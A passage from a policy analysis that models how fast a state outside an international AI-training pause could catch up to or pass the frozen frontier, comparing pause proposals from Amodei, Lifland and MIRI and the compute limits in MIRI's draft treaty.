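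The lack of stronger new models to learn from during a pause would not by itself stop a holdout from reaching the frozen frontier, because the holdout would be trying to match the strongest existing model. Access to that model would matter more. A coalition could refuse to serve users in the holdout state, though resellers already get around such bans. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk collection of their outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

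Hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. A programming assistant has to send its edits and commands to the customer's computer, so a rival can still record them and check the resulting code by running tests. ChinaTalk considers coding the area where Chinese developers have gained most from drafting.

In an early sign of what tighter access does, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tom's Hardware expects China's lag to grow to as much as nine months if distillation also becomes harder.

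The flow of published methods would also shrink if the coalition restricted research. The holdout would keep everything it had already read, downloaded or collected, so its gains would probably be quick at first and then slow down. Suppose the algorithmic gains stopped after one year and chips grew by 25 per cent a year. With a sixfold gain in that year, the holdout would reach the larger frontier in 2.2 years instead of 1.9. With a threefold gain, it would take 3.4 years instead of 2.6. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, so a coalition that wanted to remove it would have to cut off access before the pause or on its first day.

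New methods also require chips for experiments. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that small trials did not reveal their value. If this still holds, a holdout that committed all its chips to the final run would slow its own algorithmic progress, which affects the catch-up date more than chip growth does. It would do better to keep most of its chips for experiments.

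It is uncertain how much of the progress comes from experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it might come from better data, which a holdout could partly buy or have its own experts write. AI systems may also take over more of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises the concern that AI could improve its own software fast enough to make hardware limits irrelevant. A holdout could use its existing models for such research even if the coalition had banned that research among its members.

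### Passing the frontier

Distillation and copied methods can bring a holdout up to the frozen frontier but do little to take it further. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, made this point when he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Chinese media paraphrased him as saying the practice could keep closing the gap but would hardly allow ByteDance to overtake its rivals.

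To go further, the holdout would need new ideas and larger runs. In the model, each tenfold increase in the target adds ln(10) ÷ ln(g × a) years. With slow chip growth and a threefold yearly algorithmic gain, the holdout would need 1.7 years after catching up to train a model with ten times the frozen frontier's effective compute. If it managed only a 1.5-fold yearly gain on its own, it would need 3.7 years.

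Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute can innovate faster than those with plenty, and without faster innovation they would stay behind in a race. In a pause, the coalition would have stopped, so even slow progress would eventually put the holdout ahead. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at a fixed amount of training compute, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. The 0.3 estimate is based on a whole industry's research, which one state might not match.

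### The pauses people propose

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers to slow down and make time for safety work, and he ruled out a halt to training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors.

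Others want far more time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text of a treaty led by the United States and China.

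The table compares these lengths with the catch-up model, treating each as a complete freeze that China stays outside.

| Proposal | Length | Frontier of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Frontier of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | 60–90 days | Not reached | Not reached |
| Amodei's extra time | 1–2 years | Reached within the first year | Reached in the second year if methods improve sixfold or faster |
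| Lifland's slowdown | Many years | Reached | Reached, and probably passed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Potentially decades | Reached | Reached, and probably passed |

Amodei's case is easier than the table suggests, because the frontier would still be moving. But he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and the measured lead of about seven months is shorter than the year or two he hopes for. ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would deprive China of new models to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than a month for each month of slowdown. There is no settled view on how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington and found that nobody had a clear number.

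Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The times in the catch-up table are longer, at least seven months for the smaller frontier and more than a year for the larger one. This is partly because the coalition in the model also denies China chips, which an American pause alone would not do.

### MIRI's compute limits

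Under MIRI's draft treaty, states would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about 31 Ascend 950s, outside a monitored site. At the rates used for the cost estimates, 31 of these chips would need about six years at best to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A thousand would need two to four months, depending on how one counts the FLOP. Older-node chips could therefore break the ban easily, and the treaty would depend on finding them.

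Better methods would also weaken a fixed compute limit. A frontier of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is 5,000 times the proposed limit. If the compute needed to match that frontier fell 16-fold a year, a developer could do so within the limit after about three years. At sixfold it would take almost five years, and at threefold almost eight. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms for this reason. The alternative is to monitor ever smaller amounts of compute, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends.

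Over decades the holdout's hardware would wear out. Suppose its output of 500,000 H100-equivalents a year halved every two years after a tool cut-off, and each chip lasted five years. After ten years it would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents left, a tenth of its original stock but still four times the modelled cluster. If the factories stopped at once for lack of photoresist, almost all the chips would be gone by then. Either way, the holdout would have had several years to train a model, which it could keep running on any chips that remained. A pause lasting decades therefore needs China as a member, as Scher and colleagues intend, or a coalition willing to do more than withhold equipment.

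### If the coalition keeps building chips

A coalition could stop training larger models but keep making accelerators to serve its existing models and to use after the pause. A developer with 500,000 B300s, about 5 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, could repeat the 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in about 95 days if the cluster lost no more than a tenth of its time to failures. The holdout would need 1.3 to 2.6 years to do the same, even with steady algorithmic gains.

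This gap would reduce the benefit of holding out. If the coalition detected a large Chinese run, it could resume training and probably be ahead again within months, since it would have more chips and could apply the same new methods. The threat of a restart would work only if governments could detect the run and agree quickly to resume.

The growing stock of chips would also make the pause less stable from within. Any member with enough chips could break out of the pause as fast as the coalition could respond, and there would be more chips to smuggle. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory and check how its owner used it. When the pause ended, developers could combine years of new hardware with any methods discovered in the meantime, so capabilities might jump much further in one step than they would have without the pause.
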